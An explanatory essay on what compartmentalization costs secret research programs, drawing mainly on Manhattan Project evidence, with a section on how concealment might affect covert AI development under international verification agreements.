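# What compartmentalization costs secret research programs, and whether it limits hidden AI development

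## What compartmentalization is and how it can slow research

Compartmentalization is the practice of dividing a program's information so that members of one group cannot see the work of another. It usually follows a need-to-know rule, under which people receive only the information their own tasks require. Governments use it for weapons and intelligence work, and companies use it for unreleased products. The best-known example is the Manhattan Project, which built the American atomic bomb during the Second World War. Compartmentalization protects secrets because people cannot reveal what they were never told. It also stops researchers from talking to one another, which research depends on heavily. A program that hides its work may therefore slow its own research, which raises the question of whether secrecy limits how far a hidden program can get.

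Whether concealment limits hidden AI development depends on the size of the concealment penalty, which is the progress a program loses by hiding, compared with an open program that has the same people, money and equipment. If the open program would need four years and the hidden one needs six, the penalty is two years. Concealment is self-limiting when the penalty is large enough to stop the program, deter anyone from starting it, or delay it until somebody finds it or it no longer matters.

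### Four conditions that usually arrive together

"Secret research" can mean several things, and a hypothetical laboratory helps distinguish them. Sixty people there are trying to build a better battery. One group works on the chemistry, one on the casing and one on testing.

External secrecy means keeping a program's results from outsiders, however much its members share with each other. The laboratory could operate openly under its own name, let all sixty people go home every evening, and let any of them enter any room and read any notebook. It would still have external secrecy if none of them could publish results or discuss them with outsiders.

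Suppose the laboratory lifted the ban and published everything at the end of each year, but didn't let the chemists see the testers' data before then, perhaps to stop them from tuning their cells to the tests. It would have compartmentalization without lasting secrecy. If it instead let all sixty staff publish and read one another's notebooks, but moved them to an island with no visitors and a supply boat twice a month, it would have isolation, the physical or social separation of a program's staff from the outside world.

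In the last case, the laboratory is back in town, posing as a paint manufacturer. The sixty talk freely at work, go home at night and may publish some of their chemistry as paint research, but outsiders do not know that anyone there is working on batteries. The laboratory is now a covert program, one that hides its existence or its true purpose. Pozen's *Deep Secrecy* makes a similar distinction in law. A secret is deep when officials conceal the fact that they are concealing something, and shallow when the public knows that officials are withholding a particular item. Pozen treats the difference as a matter of degree, which depends on how many people know of the secret, who they are, how much they know and how soon they learn it.

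Real programs usually combine compartmentalization with covertness and a remote site, for good reasons. Joseph and Poznansky (2024) argue in *Secret Innovation* that agencies need internal secrecy to keep secrets from outsiders. A spy who gets in learns less if few people know the important facts, and a leaker with narrow access has fewer documents to release. Their term "internal secrecy" is broader than compartmentalization because it also covers staff who keep things from their own superiors. A covert sponsor has further reasons to compartmentalize the work and choose a remote site. When such a program is slow, historians cannot easily tell whether compartmentalization, remoteness or covertness slowed it.

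### How walls can cost progress

Quist's *Security Classification of Information*, a study of the American classification system, gives the fullest list of costs. Much of the list concerns ideas that never get combined. Quist argues that nobody can predict when the next advance will come or who will make it, and that insights often come from a neighboring field. But under a need-to-know rule, somebody has to decide in advance which information each task requires. For example, a battery chemist with a leaking cell cannot ask for the casing group's solution if she does not know it exists.

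Information also spreads differently in classified research. In open laboratories, it often enters through what Quist calls a technological gatekeeper, a person who gathers information from outside and passes it on to colleagues. In classified fields, information moves mostly in written reports, and no such gatekeeper is apparent. Quist suggests need-to-know as a possible cause.

Groups that cannot see each other's work will also sometimes duplicate it. Where the duplication happens depends on whether the secrecy is external or internal. External secrecy keeps information from getting out but still lets it in, so battery chemists under a publication ban can still read every journal. The duplicated effort then falls mostly on outsiders, who repeat what the laboratory already knows. Secrecy between colleagues causes duplication inside the program. A large part of Quist's case against classification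 concerns harm to science and technology at large, and that harm does not count toward the concealment penalty.

External secrecy alone is enough to make errors last longer. Quist cites a 1965 report of the American Association for the Advancement of Science, according to which every study contains some errors and omissions, and open criticism removes them. A laboratory that does not publish loses its outside critics. If it also compartmentalizes its work, perhaps only a dozen people will see a mistake that sixty might otherwise have caught. Another harm Quist lists is the wrong decisions that people, including managers, make when access rules keep relevant facts from them.

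Some of the loss is time and money. Secret programs have to investigate new staff before granting a clearance, which is official permission to see secret material, and they have to mark, store and count documents. Companies have similar expenses. Liebeskind (1997), in *Keeping Organizational Secrets*, examined the rules, pay schemes and structural isolation that firms use to protect knowledge, and concluded that these methods are difficult and costly. For *Knowledge protection in firms* (2018), Elliot, Patacconi and colleagues interviewed staff at HP Labs, the research arm of the computer company Hewlett-Packard. Staff complained of delay more often than of the problems the researchers had expected, which were harm to creativity or to the quality of decisions.

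That finding deserves some caution because it comes from a single company, which largely trusted its employees to handle security themselves. Interviews also favor problems that people notice, such as a week spent waiting for permission, over ones they don't, such as an idea that never reached them.

Recruitment gets harder mainly when a program is covert or isolated. The paint factory cannot advertise for battery chemists or describe the job to a candidate it does not yet trust. Anyone who accepts may have to give up publishing under their own name, which is how most scientists build a career.

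Keeping secrets for an employer has mixed effects on motivation. *Secrets at work* (Slepian, Anicich and Halevy, 2024) reports five main studies and two supplementary ones, with 12,211 participants in all. People who kept secrets for their employer felt more isolated, which was associated with more stress, but they also felt higher in status and found their work more meaningful. The stress lowered their job satisfaction, while the sense of meaning raised it. The studies did not measure how much people produced. In an article from Columbia Business School, Slepian says that some employees who are kept out of secrets experience even necessary ones as a betrayal, and may then put in less effort and speak up less about problems.

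In a report for the Pentagon, a task force of the Defense Science Board (1970), whose members included the nuclear physicist Edward Teller, warned that classifying technical information can easily do more harm than good, because it stifles critical review and breeds frustration. The task force was most critical of "special access" limits, which restrict a program further than an ordinary clearance does. It thought these limits were more likely than not to seriously impede difficult technical programs. The members had long experience of secret work, which gives their view some weight, but they offered no measurements and left financial costs aside.

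### What secrecy can buy

Compartmentalization also has benefits, though not all of them are gains in speed. A group that hears only about its own task plausibly has fewer meetings to attend and fewer side problems to distract it, but this benefit is very hard to measure.

The theory of how secrecy protects research from interference is more developed. Joseph and Poznansky model an agency with one researcher and one manager, in which whoever authorizes a controversial step takes the full blame for it and the other person takes only a fraction. In an open agency the researcher must ask permission before running even a pilot study, while in a secret one she can run the pilot first and ask afterwards.

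To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose the person responsible for a pilot bears 2 units of blame, the person responsible for deployment bears 6, and a bystander to either step bears a quarter as much. A successful device is worth 10 units to both the researcher and the manager. The pilot has a 30 percent chance of revealing a success, and nobody would deploy the device otherwise. If the manager has to approve both steps, he expects to gain 0.3 × (10 − 6) = 1.2 from going ahead. That is less than the 2 units of blame he would bear for the pilot, so he refuses. The researcher expects to gain 0.3 × (10 − 1.5) = 2.55 from a secret pilot, because the manager will bear most of the blame for deployment. That exceeds her 2 units of blame for the pilot, so she proceeds, although her values and her sensitivity to blame are identical to his. The manager also has a reason not to look, because he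 bears only 0.5 units of blame for a pilot he knew nothing about and expects to gain 1.2.

On this account, secrecy protects strange or risky ideas from an early veto by keeping a researcher's work hidden from her boss. The argument doesn't require chemists and testers to keep their work hidden from each other. Joseph and Poznansky also grant that open organizations have the advantage later, when an idea needs many people to refine it.

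Compartmentalization can also keep information from rivals. *Knowledge protection in firms* describes a trade-off in which a firm should restrict communication more when a leak would be costly, and less when it can trust its staff or rely on patents and contracts. This secrecy protects a program's lead but does not speed up its work, and any delay the security rules cause reduces that lead. The Defense Science Board's task force thought secrecy was most useful close to design and production, for detailed drawings and manufacturing techniques, and least useful for basic research. It guessed that tightly controlled information would stay secret for about five years on average, and advised against counting on more than one year for anything vital.

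### Why the penalty is hard to measure

Joseph and Poznansky ask whether secretive agencies innovate because of their secrecy or in spite of it. To answer that for any one program, an investigator would want to compare it with an open program that had the same people, budget and problem, but one hardly ever exists.

Comparing secret programs with ordinary open research is a poor way to measure how much compartmentalization slows work, because governments tend to hide the projects they care about most, and those projects often get unusual money, talent and priority. A secret program that finishes in three years may seem to show that secrecy doesn't slow research, even though an open program with the same budget and staff might have finished in two. The comparison can also make secrecy look more harmful than it is. If secrecy protects projects that are unlikely to succeed, as Joseph and Poznansky's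 model predicts, then secret programs will abandon more of their ideas after testing them, and a high failure rate will be weak evidence that compartmentalization did any damage.

Compartmentalization can also change during a program. Borpujari, in *Adaptive Secrecy in the Making of the Atomic Bomb*, describes sharing and concealment as practices that changed as the work went on, with in-groups, out-groups and groups in between. A program like that has no single degree of compartmentalization to compare with its speed.

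The remaining evidence is indirect. It consists of changes in speed after a program relaxes its rules, differences between sites under one sponsor, and testimony from people who were there. Each can help, as long as funding, staff and leadership did not change at the same time.

### What "self-limiting" can mean

If secrecy does slow a program substantially, three different things might follow, and evidence for one is not evidence for the others.

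Compartmentalization may cause a program to fail, either because its groups never assemble the pieces or because an uncorrected error sinks the design. This is the strongest claim, and a program that reached its goal under heavy secrecy counts against it. The program may also work but finish too late, which depends on the deadline it faces. Two extra years are harmless if nobody is looking and no rival is close, but they are fatal if they stretch the effort to six years and inspectors arrive in the fifth. Finally, the sponsor may look at the likely delay and never start. That decision depends on the delay the sponsor expects, which may be far from the true one, so an overconfident government will go ahead with a hopeless project and a timid one may drop a project that would have worked. This effect is also the hardest of the three to document, because a program that nobody began leaves few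 records.

### Why agreements on AI raise the question

How much compartmentalization slows research matters to anyone drafting an agreement to restrict autonomous AI agents, which are AI systems that use tools to pursue a goal over many steps with little human direction. Such an agreement could control compute, the computing capacity used to train, test or run AI systems. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, argues that if only compute were controlled, progress could continue through better data and algorithms, so a durable halt on advanced AI would have to restrict research too. Inspectors would then have to look for algorithmic insights, the techniques and design knowledge that materially improve an AI system, and these are much easier to hide than a nuclear reactor.

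Scher distinguishes a covert state project, which inspectors may not know exists, from an established AI company, which they can visit and audit. Someone has to find the covert project before inspectors can check what it does. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) points out that a state might hide or disperse its data centers, and that checking public AI products would miss violations that never reach the public. If concealment slows a covert project badly, inspectors have more time and an agreement can tolerate some gaps in detection. If concealment slows it only slightly, the agreement depends almost entirely on finding the project early.

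Secrecy could make an AI program harder to staff. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimates that only hundreds to thousands of experts can contribute to frontier AI development, chip design or chip fabrication, and suggests tracking them. Scher's estimate of the total number of researchers relevant to frontier AI is higher, in the tens of thousands, but still low enough to monitor. He also expects a legal ban to deter many of them, and informally guesses that total effort on frontier AI research would fall to between 1 and 10 percent of its earlier level, though he calls this figure speculative. It probably applies better to companies and lone researchers than to a state project, because a state decides which laws to enforce at home.

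The threat of exposure can slow secret research further. The measures Scher lists include secure channels and rewards for whistleblowers, and a sponsor who fears informers has reason to compartmentalize more by telling fewer people what the project is for. How long this would hold is uncertain, because Scher also expects AI systems to do a growing share of AI research, perhaps eventually all of it, and copies of an AI system don't need to be recruited, given security clearance or reassured.

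## The Manhattan Project: information barriers between sites

Few secret programs left as much testimony about compartmentalization as the Manhattan Project, and one of its physicists estimated the delay it caused. In *Open Secrecy and Social Capital in Technological Innovation*, an early draft of his work on the project, Borpujari (2021) puts the project's cost at more than two billion dollars and its total workforce over the years at more than 600,000. The project was trying to obtain one of two explosives, uranium-235 or plutonium. Uranium-235 is a form, or isotope, of uranium that makes up less than one percent of the natural metal. Plutonium is an element that reactors can make from ordinary uranium. Physicists at Columbia University in New York and at the University of Chicago did much of the early research. Factories at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, separated uranium-235, reactors at Hanford,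 Washington, made plutonium, and a laboratory at Los Alamos, New Mexico, designed the bombs.

Barriers between these groups existed before the Army ran the project. According to the National Counterintelligence Center's *Security and the Manhattan Project*, the civilian committee that took over uranium research in June 1940 already required strict compartmentalization. General Leslie Groves of the Army's engineers took charge in September 1942. The most famous complaint about compartmentalization concerns 1940 and 1941, before his appointment.

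### What Groves allowed and forbade

Groves's organization made need-to-know its basic rule. It also told managers to divide employees into small teams as far as possible. Teams could not inspect or discuss each other's work.

The Army applied these rules far beyond the laboratories. Its officers split up blueprints so that no reader could work out what the whole project was for. They told suppliers not to make and assemble an item in the same place, and had plant managers spread orders for raw materials among several firms. At Oak Ridge, almost 5,000 people ran the machines of one separation plant without knowing why, and officials gave workers there a plausible but false account of the process. A woman in an Oak Ridge laundry held each clean uniform up to an instrument and sent it back for another wash if the instrument clicked. At Los Alamos, Borpujari reports, the officer commanding more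 than a thousand technically skilled soldiers didn't know what the laboratory was for and loudly called its staff draft dodgers.

Ignorance of this kind probably delayed the research little, since laundry workers weren't expected to improve the bomb. The restrictions on scientists matter more here. In *Loose Talk*, Shapin considers scientists the most important group whose knowledge the Army limited, and notes that they were civilians used to fairly open communication. Inside Los Alamos they could discuss the work at a weekly colloquium, but scientists at different sites generally needed a written agreement before exchanging anything.

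In June 1943 Groves met Arthur Compton, who directed the Chicago laboratory, and J. Robert Oppenheimer, who directed Los Alamos, to decide what information the two laboratories could share. Information could pass only if it would benefit the work at both places. Read literally, that rule would block a Chicago measurement that only Los Alamos could use. The three men also put certain information about production reactors, weapons and schedules off limits. They named the people who could take part in the exchange and specified when to use reports, secret letters or visits. For the most sensitive questions, Oppenheimer or a designated group leader had to go to Chicago. Anyone who needed something the agreement didn't cover had to apply to Groves or his district engineer.

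Richard Tolman, Groves's scientific adviser, suspected these terms would be too strict. In the following weeks, Oppenheimer and Edward Teller, who was working part-time at Los Alamos, also worried about poor communication with the other sites. Compton had suggested in December 1942 that more senior people should be exempt from compartmentalization altogether.

Groves adopted his policy partly for security. Project leaders wanted the Axis powers to learn nothing about the work, and Groves also wanted to keep the bomb from the Soviet Union. His other reason was to keep people concentrated on their own jobs. He thought the rule "greatly improved overall efficiency by making our people stick to their knitting", and he did not believe the project existed to satisfy anyone's scientific curiosity.

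Project leaders found no evidence of Axis espionage, but Soviet agents got valuable information from Los Alamos, partly through the physicist Klaus Fuchs. Barriers between sites could do little to stop a spy who worked inside the bomb laboratory. Groves's claim about efficiency is plausible, but he gave no comparison to support it, and he was defending his own rules.

The scientists were also divided over compartmentalization. Edward Condon left Los Alamos after a month, partly because of it. James Franck, a physicist who had led chemistry research at Chicago, conceded in September 1945 that the officers had been right to be unrelenting, but he also thought the policy had wasted talent, manpower and "precious time".

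### Szilard's case against compartmentalization

The most detailed criticism came from Leo Szilard, a Hungarian-born physicist who worked at Columbia and then at Chicago. On 28 February 1944 he wrote a long memorandum, *Proposed Conversation with Bush*, to prepare for a meeting with Vannevar Bush, who had directed the uranium research before the Army took over.

Szilard wanted to keep fission research secret from outsiders without compartmentalizing it. He had urged physicists to withhold their papers on fission well before the government asked them to, and in 1940 he suggested drawing up a list of trustworthy people who could speak freely to one another. His memorandum is useful because it tries to isolate the harm done by barriers between colleagues.

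His main example is the size of a uranium bomb. A bomb needs a critical mass, the smallest amount of material that can sustain a chain reaction. If the critical mass of uranium-235 were a few kilograms, a separation factory would be worth building, but if it were many tons, nobody could separate enough of it or carry the bomb in an aircraft. The critical mass depends partly on how readily neutrons split uranium-235, a quantity physicists call its fission cross section.

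At Columbia, Szilard and Enrico Fermi studied fission while Harold Urey worked on separating isotopes. In the autumn of 1940, officials prohibited groups like these from freely exchanging views. Contracts signed that November barred Fermi and Szilard from learning about the centrifuge, a candidate machine for separating uranium-235. Szilard argued that the people who had made the nuclear measurements so had no reason to ask what a lump of separated uranium-235 would do, while the people trying to separate it lacked the measurements. A few British physicists who could discuss both subjects saw that a small bomb was possible, and had their government tell the Americans in mid-1941.

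Szilard's own account weakens this argument. He and Walter Zinn had made measurements in 1939 that gave information on the cross section, but Szilard never wrote them up because, he says, he was too discouraged after Urey had to stop discussing centrifuges with him. Discouragement is a real cost of exclusion, but it is different from keeping a finished result from someone who needs it. Szilard adds that his group would have done the calculation if Urey had known the value and if they had expected isotope separation to get adequate support, so the calculation also depended on money.

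The dates are a bigger problem for the idea that secrecy held the Americans back. Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, two refugee physicists in Birmingham, made the crucial British calculation in March 1940. American physicists could still talk to one another fairly freely then and for some months afterwards, yet they did not reach the same conclusion, perhaps partly because they were working on something else. Mark Oliphant, a physicist who visited from Britain in 1941, found that Fermi was interested in whether a reactor would work, not in bombs.

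### The eighteen months

In the memorandum, Szilard described individual delays of four, five and six months but gave no total. The well-known figure of eighteen months comes from his testimony to a Senate committee on 10 December 1945. Leviero's *New York Times* report from that day, *Army, Navy Shape Bomb Test at Sea*, says Szilard blamed compartmentalization for the delay. The Associated Press quoted his "best guess" that the bomb could have been ready around the spring of 1944. He reasoned that if Americans had understood in the autumn of 1940 that a small bomb was possible, they would most likely have had bombs before the invasion of Europe.

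The figure of eighteen months does not follow from the dates. The British message arrived in the middle of 1941, roughly nine months after the autumn of 1940. Having the idea nine months sooner would have produced a bomb eighteen months sooner only if the government had also acted on it much faster than it did on the British message.

Nothing in the government's record suggests it would have. The uranium program began with a committee under Lyman Briggs in October 1939. According to *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*, Briggs reported the first transfer of money, $6,000 for materials, in February 1940, and the committee did not meet again until late April. In June 1940 a group of scientists under Urey recommended spending about half a million dollars on a chain-reaction experiment. According to Szilard, officials dissolved the group at its first meeting because some members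 were not long-standing American citizens. He also says funding remained inadequate until December 1941.

Briggs also kept information from members of his own committee, for reasons Szilard did not know. Oliphant later recalled that Briggs had put the British reports in his safe without showing them to the committee. A need-to-know rule would not have justified this, because the committee plainly needed the information.

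Compartmentalization could therefore account for at most about nine months of the delay through this missed insight, and probably much less, since the Americans had missed it even before the restrictions. Slow committees, little money and distrust of foreigners explain the rest at least as well. None of that delay came from Groves's rules, which did not exist yet, although the Associated Press reported that Szilard blamed Army officers.

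The setting is another reason for caution, because the committee was working out a national policy on atomic energy and Szilard was campaigning. The historian Alex Wellerstein writes on his Nuclear Secrecy Blog that Szilard and the scientists' movement argued very hard in late 1945 that secrecy had slowed them down. Szilard also had personal reasons to resent Army security. According to the Department of Energy's short biography *Leo Szilard*, Groves drafted a letter in October 1942 proposing to intern him and kept him under surveillance throughout the war.

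The 1944 memorandum is better evidence than the testimony because it is closer to the events and far more specific, though Szilard was too pessimistic in it. He gave about an even chance of success to both the main Hanford reactors and the Oak Ridge gas diffusion plant, which separated isotopes by pumping uranium gas through porous barriers, and both worked. He also said he would not be too surprised if Germany produced the first atomic bombs, using centrifuges. He may have been wrong partly because he was guessing about projects he wasn't allowed to examine.

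### Smaller delays, some of them more convincing

Szilard's example about uranium metal is stronger than the one about the bomb. The Chicago group needed large amounts of pure metal for its first reactor, and efforts to make it with calcium were failing. Szilard arranged a trial of a different method, which used magnesium to extract the metal from uranium tetrafluoride. The trial succeeded, and another scientist soon raised production to two tons a day. Urey's project already had uranium tetrafluoride in 1941, but officials withheld this from Szilard, so he could not act until the middle of 1942.

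This delay probably mattered, because the reactor could not run without the material. By Szilard's account, the first chain reaction, on 2 December 1942, took place within two days of the pure materials becoming available. If he had started on magnesium several months sooner, the reactor might have run sooner too, though perhaps not by the same number of months. But he also attributes the delay to the Chicago laboratory having no authority to buy its own materials, because Washington had given that job to someone else.

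Szilard blamed two other delays on a January 1942 order to stop talking to Teller, who did not yet have clearance. He thought that without the order, scientists would have recognized the importance of purifying plutonium six months earlier and started sooner on the theory of how to set off a bomb.

At Westinghouse, which was developing the centrifuge, the engineers who knew its purpose could not tell some of the colleagues whose goodwill they needed to get facilities. The work fell behind, and the project largely abandoned the centrifuge, which Szilard suspected was a mistake. Centrifuges became the standard way to enrich uranium decades later, but only after engineers had greatly improved them. Szilard may therefore have been right about the method but overestimated what it could have done during the war.

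These delays overlap, so adding them up would exaggerate the total. Many other delays in the memorandum have little to do with compartmentalization. Szilard says the government lost four months by choosing an engineering contractor that could not do the job, and five by moving an experimental reactor from the Chicago area to Tennessee. He says the Chicago scientists knew about both decisions and almost all thought both were wrong. Better access to information would not have given them the authority they lacked to change those decisions.

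### Scientists and factories

Szilard judged the project from inside a laboratory. Goldberg (1995), in *Groves and the Scientists*, takes General Groves's side more seriously. He notes that histories of the project had emphasized the brilliance of the scientists, especially at Los Alamos. In Goldberg's view, Groves understood that the scientists' contributions were crucial but only one of many essential components.

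This affects the concealment penalty. If a physicist loses three months because nobody told him about a result, the bomb arrives three months late only if everyone else is waiting for him. If a factory needs another year of construction anyway, the lost time may not matter. A comparison between free and restricted laboratories would also miss much of what set the project's pace. But Goldberg's point does not support Groves's claim that need-to-know raised efficiency, because industrial work also depends on people sharing information.

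Szilard gave an example from Hanford, where the chemical company du Pont was building reactors designed by the Chicago physicist Eugene Wigner. Fermi offered to go to Wilmington, Delaware, to help du Pont's engineers, as did Wigner and his group, but the company declined. The Chicago physicists received the blueprints but said they could not tell from these alone whether the reactors would function properly.

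The Chicago staff were left with what they called the "question-answer" game. Someone might ask them, for instance, how far apart neighboring reactors should be for safety. Knowing nothing else about the plan, they would make the most pessimistic assumptions they could and answer ten miles. Szilard thought they would have given a very different answer if they had seen the whole problem and could have weighed safety against labor, materials and time. He said the result was a sprawling site with 180 miles of roads and 160 miles of railroad.

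Separating the two staffs also delayed work on some technical problems. Early in 1943 Chicago stopped working on several of them because it understood that du Pont was handling them. One was how to seal 50,000 pieces of uranium in aluminum cans so that cooling water could not reach the metal. Du Pont had not solved these problems by the end of the year, so Chicago had to take them up again. The canning problem was still unsolved about four months before the planned start. Secrecy may not have been the main cause, since a contractor can turn down a customer's help for other reasons, such as keeping control over a design it has to build.

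### Unsafe uranium at Oak Ridge

A later episode at Oak Ridge is easier to attribute to need-to-know rules. Richard Feynman, a physicist at Los Alamos during the war, described it in his lecture *Los Alamos from Below*. Oak Ridge was having trouble measuring the purity of its uranium-235, and the Los Alamos physicist Emilio Segrè went there to help despite the Army's objections. He saw workers moving a tank of uranium solution and asked whether they planned to handle the purified material the same way. They did, and they did not know that it could be dangerous.

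According to Feynman, the Army knew roughly how much uranium-235 a bomb needed, and assumed the plant was safe because it would never hold that much. But water slows neutrons, and slow neutrons split uranium-235 far more readily than fast ones, so a much smaller quantity dissolved in water can start a chain reaction. The radiation could kill people nearby, even though the uranium would not explode like a bomb.

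Physicists at Los Alamos calculated how much material the Oak Ridge plant could safely collect in one place, and Oppenheimer sent Feynman to deliver the results. Oppenheimer told him that if the officers objected to his explaining the physics, he should say that Los Alamos could not take responsibility for the plant's safety unless the staff there knew how the process worked. The officer in charge thought about it for a few minutes and agreed. Feynman then explained how neutrons behave, and the engineers changed their designs.

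Feynman was a famous storyteller, and Wellerstein treats his tales as the classic version of the story that secrecy is absurd and enforced by stupid people. But the physics in this account is right, and a lack of money or priority doesn't explain the mistake. The workers lacked a short lesson that someone at another site could have given them at any time. Nobody seems to have estimated how long the redesign took, so the episode shows a serious risk but not the length of the delay.

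### Thermal diffusion

The Navy had its own method of separating uranium isotopes, called thermal diffusion. The physicist Philip Abelson put a liquid uranium compound between a hot surface and a cold one, and the lighter isotope tended to collect near the hot side. The process was simple, but it needed enormous amounts of steam to produce highly enriched uranium. President Roosevelt had left the Navy out of the main bomb program, and contact between the two efforts was poor.

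In the spring of 1944 Oppenheimer learned of Abelson's progress and realized that thermal diffusion could enrich the uranium slightly before another plant enriched it further. For example, raising the uranium-235 content from 0.7 to 0.85 percent would give the second plant about a fifth more uranium-235 in each ton. Groves approved the idea, and contractors built a thermal diffusion plant at Oak Ridge within months. Acquisition Talk's *The Manhattan Project did not follow so-called “best practices” for management* (2020) quotes the management researchers Lenfle and Loch, who call the discovery a breakthrough. They credit the project with running several methods in parallel and staying willing to add new ones.

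At the 1954 hearing on Oppenheimer's security clearance, Groves agreed that overlooking thermal diffusion as one stage of a larger process had been a terrible scientific blunder. In his memoir, *Now It Can Be Told*, he wrote that if he had appreciated its possibilities, he would have started much sooner and built a bigger plant. He thought this would have made an appreciable difference to uranium-235 output in June and July 1945. That suggests a worthwhile gain near the end of the war, but far less than eighteen months.

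Compartmentalization was only part of the cause. Groves and his advisers had known about the Navy's work since 1942, but they judged it as a rival to the other enrichment methods and didn't consider whether it could supply material for them. Oppenheimer, however, badly needed the uranium and did not have Abelson's results. Soon after he got them, he saw that the methods could be combined. Szilard had described this kind of loss, and this case fits his theory better than his own example about the size of the bomb.

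### Secrecy that changed with the work

Barriers evidently did different kinds of damage at different stages, and the project's secrecy practices also changed. Borpujari's model of "adaptive secrecy" (*Organization Science*, 2025) describes how those practices changed from early research to large-scale work.

At first nobody knew which findings to keep secret. In 1940 the Princeton physicist Louis Turner asked Szilard whether to publish a speculative paper on making plutonium from ordinary uranium, and Szilard advised him to wait. That summer Abelson and Edwin McMillan, who knew nothing of this exchange, published similar ideas from Berkeley, so Turner's voluntary delay did not protect the idea.

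As the program grew, its leaders had to decide who could know the secret. In the model Gustafsson describes in *How covert innovation can work in practice*, organizations formalize access and tell people that a secret exists and why it matters, but not what it is. Du Pont's directors, for example, knew there was a project but not what it was for. Later, when a large workforce cannot know the secret, managers have to give people enough technical background to do their jobs. Feynman did this at Oak Ridge with his lesson on neutrons, but only after Segrè had noticed the danger by chance.

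The model helps explain why the same rule can hamper research but do fairly little harm in production. A plant manager can often list what an operator needs to know, but nobody could have made such a list for Szilard in 1940. The contrast has limits, since managers can get the list wrong in a factory too, as the Oak Ridge episode shows. Borpujari chose a project that succeeded, so his model explains how people worked around secrecy better than it explains how much time they lost to it.

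People can get used to compartmentalization without working well under it. The National Counterintelligence Center says most project staff had accepted it as a fact of life by early 1944. But Szilard, writing at about the same time, thought many Chicago scientists no longer saw the project's success as their responsibility. He suggested measuring their morale by counting the lights on after dinner in Eckhart Hall, where they had their offices, and reported that there were none.

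## Los Alamos: open discussion inside a closed laboratory

The barriers Szilard complained about were mostly between sites. Scientists within Los Alamos could talk to one another fairly freely, which was partly why the project's leaders had brought them together there. David Hawkins, who wrote the laboratory's official history, explained that even early work on the bomb's nuclear specifications had suffered because no organization was "united in one locality". Los Alamos reprinted his explanation in a 1983 collection of wartime documents. The laboratory resembled the imaginary battery laboratory on its island, except that its staff could not publish.

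### The terms of the isolation

On paper, Los Alamos was severely isolated. According to the Nuclear Museum's *Security and Secrecy* (2014), guards checked passes around the clock, censors read incoming and outgoing mail, and nobody could travel to another project site without Groves's permission. Edward Condon, the Westinghouse physicist who was briefly Oppenheimer's deputy, described even harsher plans. In the American Institute of Physics' oral history interview *Edward Condon* (1968), he recalled Groves saying that anyone who moved in would have to stay until six months after the war, without even a weekend in Santa Fe.

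In practice, the restrictions were looser than that. Feynman regularly visited his wife, who was in Albuquerque with tuberculosis. He also claimed that workmen had cut a hole in the fence, and that he kept walking out through the gate and back in through the hole until the sergeant on duty grew suspicious.

Oppenheimer had unusual control over secrecy at Los Alamos. Groves and Conant (1943), in *Groves-Conant Letter to Oppenheimer*, made him responsible for secrecy among the civilians and their families, and told the guards' commander to enforce the precautions Oppenheimer thought necessary. James Conant, who chaired the project's senior group of scientists, would also give him "complete access to the scientific world", so information could still come in from outside.

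Oppenheimer understood that this freedom was conditional. At a planning meeting in March 1943, he warned his colleagues that if they mishandled secrecy, the authorities would clamp down so hard that many of them would leave.

Groves and Conant also planned to commission the scientists as officers later, but not before 1944. According to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*, the physicists Robert Bacher and Isidor Rabi had objected that a military laboratory was a bad place for research. The laboratory stayed civilian throughout the war.

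### White badges and the weekly colloquium

Badge colors showed how much each person was allowed to know. Senior scientists wore white badges, generally knew that the project was building an atomic bomb, and could attend talks about its progress and main problems. Construction workers and junior engineers generally wore red or blue badges and worked under the usual need-to-know rule.

In April 1943 Robert Serber, who had worked on bomb theory with Oppenheimer at Berkeley, lectured to physicists arriving at Los Alamos on everything the theorists knew about the bomb and what they still had to measure. Condon wrote up the lectures as the *Los Alamos Primer*, which the laboratory gave to newcomers for the rest of the war. Under a strict need-to-know rule, newcomers would have received only the few pages relevant to their own work.

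The weekly colloquium began in May. Hans Bethe, who led the theoretical division, suggested it, and Edward Teller ran it. Seidel's *Here's your damned organization chart* describes how Oppenheimer got Groves to allow it. Groves had wanted the laboratory to follow the same need-to-know policy as the rest of the project, and he called the colloquium a major security hazard. Oppenheimer replied that it could improve security, because staff who understood the work would see why they had to keep it secret. Groves gave way for the sake of morale and unity, but he forbade discussion of work at other laboratories or of production schedules.

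Ben Diven, a laboratory veteran, says in the Nuclear Museum's *Innovation Through Teamwork* that every staff member could attend, which he guessed meant hundreds of people. Group leaders usually described what they were working on and where they were stuck. Very often, Diven says, somebody with no connection to the group had an idea that turned out to matter. Another veteran, Haskell Sheinberg, remembers speakers ending with a list of their problems and asking, "who can help me?"

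The historian David Kaiser goes further and says the project could not have succeeded without this kind of discussion. Hawkins, who was much closer to the events, thought the colloquium did more to maintain a sense of common effort than to spread information. His more modest claim seems safer, because the veterans were speaking long afterwards and gave no example of an idea that came out of a colloquium. Open discussion may still have been important, since most of it presumably took place in offices and group meetings. Sheinberg says Oppenheimer encouraged people to talk to anyone in the laboratory who could help them.

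Many people at Los Alamos had no part in the open discussion. One woman who operated a desk calculator told the Nuclear Museum that she knew her work was connected with the war and might end it quickly, but asked no questions.

### Condon's resignation

Condon resigned on 26 April 1943, before the first colloquium and after about six weeks at most. He told Oppenheimer that compartmentalization meant doing an extremely difficult job "with three hands tied behind your back". Seidel says Condon believed the security rules would prevent effective contact with the other parts of the project. His letter is therefore useful evidence about barriers between Los Alamos and the other sites, but provides little evidence about barriers inside the laboratory.

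Condon gave other reasons for leaving in his 1968 interview with the American Institute of Physics: poor water and power supplies, Groves's plan to commission the scientists, the lack of a high school for his daughter, and pressure from Westinghouse to return to radar work. He did not think any single reason had been decisive. His resignation letter is better evidence of what angered him at the time, since the interview took place 25 years later. But he may also have found it easier to cite a principle in the letter than a personal reason such as his daughter's schooling.

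One of his complaints was that scientists could not contact suppliers directly. They had to send orders by teletype to a purchasing officer in Los Angeles, which caused delays. *The Los Alamos Computing Facility During the Manhattan Project* (Archer 2021) gives an example of how the Army could limit the problems secrecy caused. IBM could not know where its calculating machines were going, so it could not send anyone to assemble them. But the Army had already drafted IBM's best maintenance man for these machines, and it posted him to Los Alamos. The machines arrived three days before he did, and Feynman and two colleagues assembled them without him. A hidden program without military support would have had more trouble.

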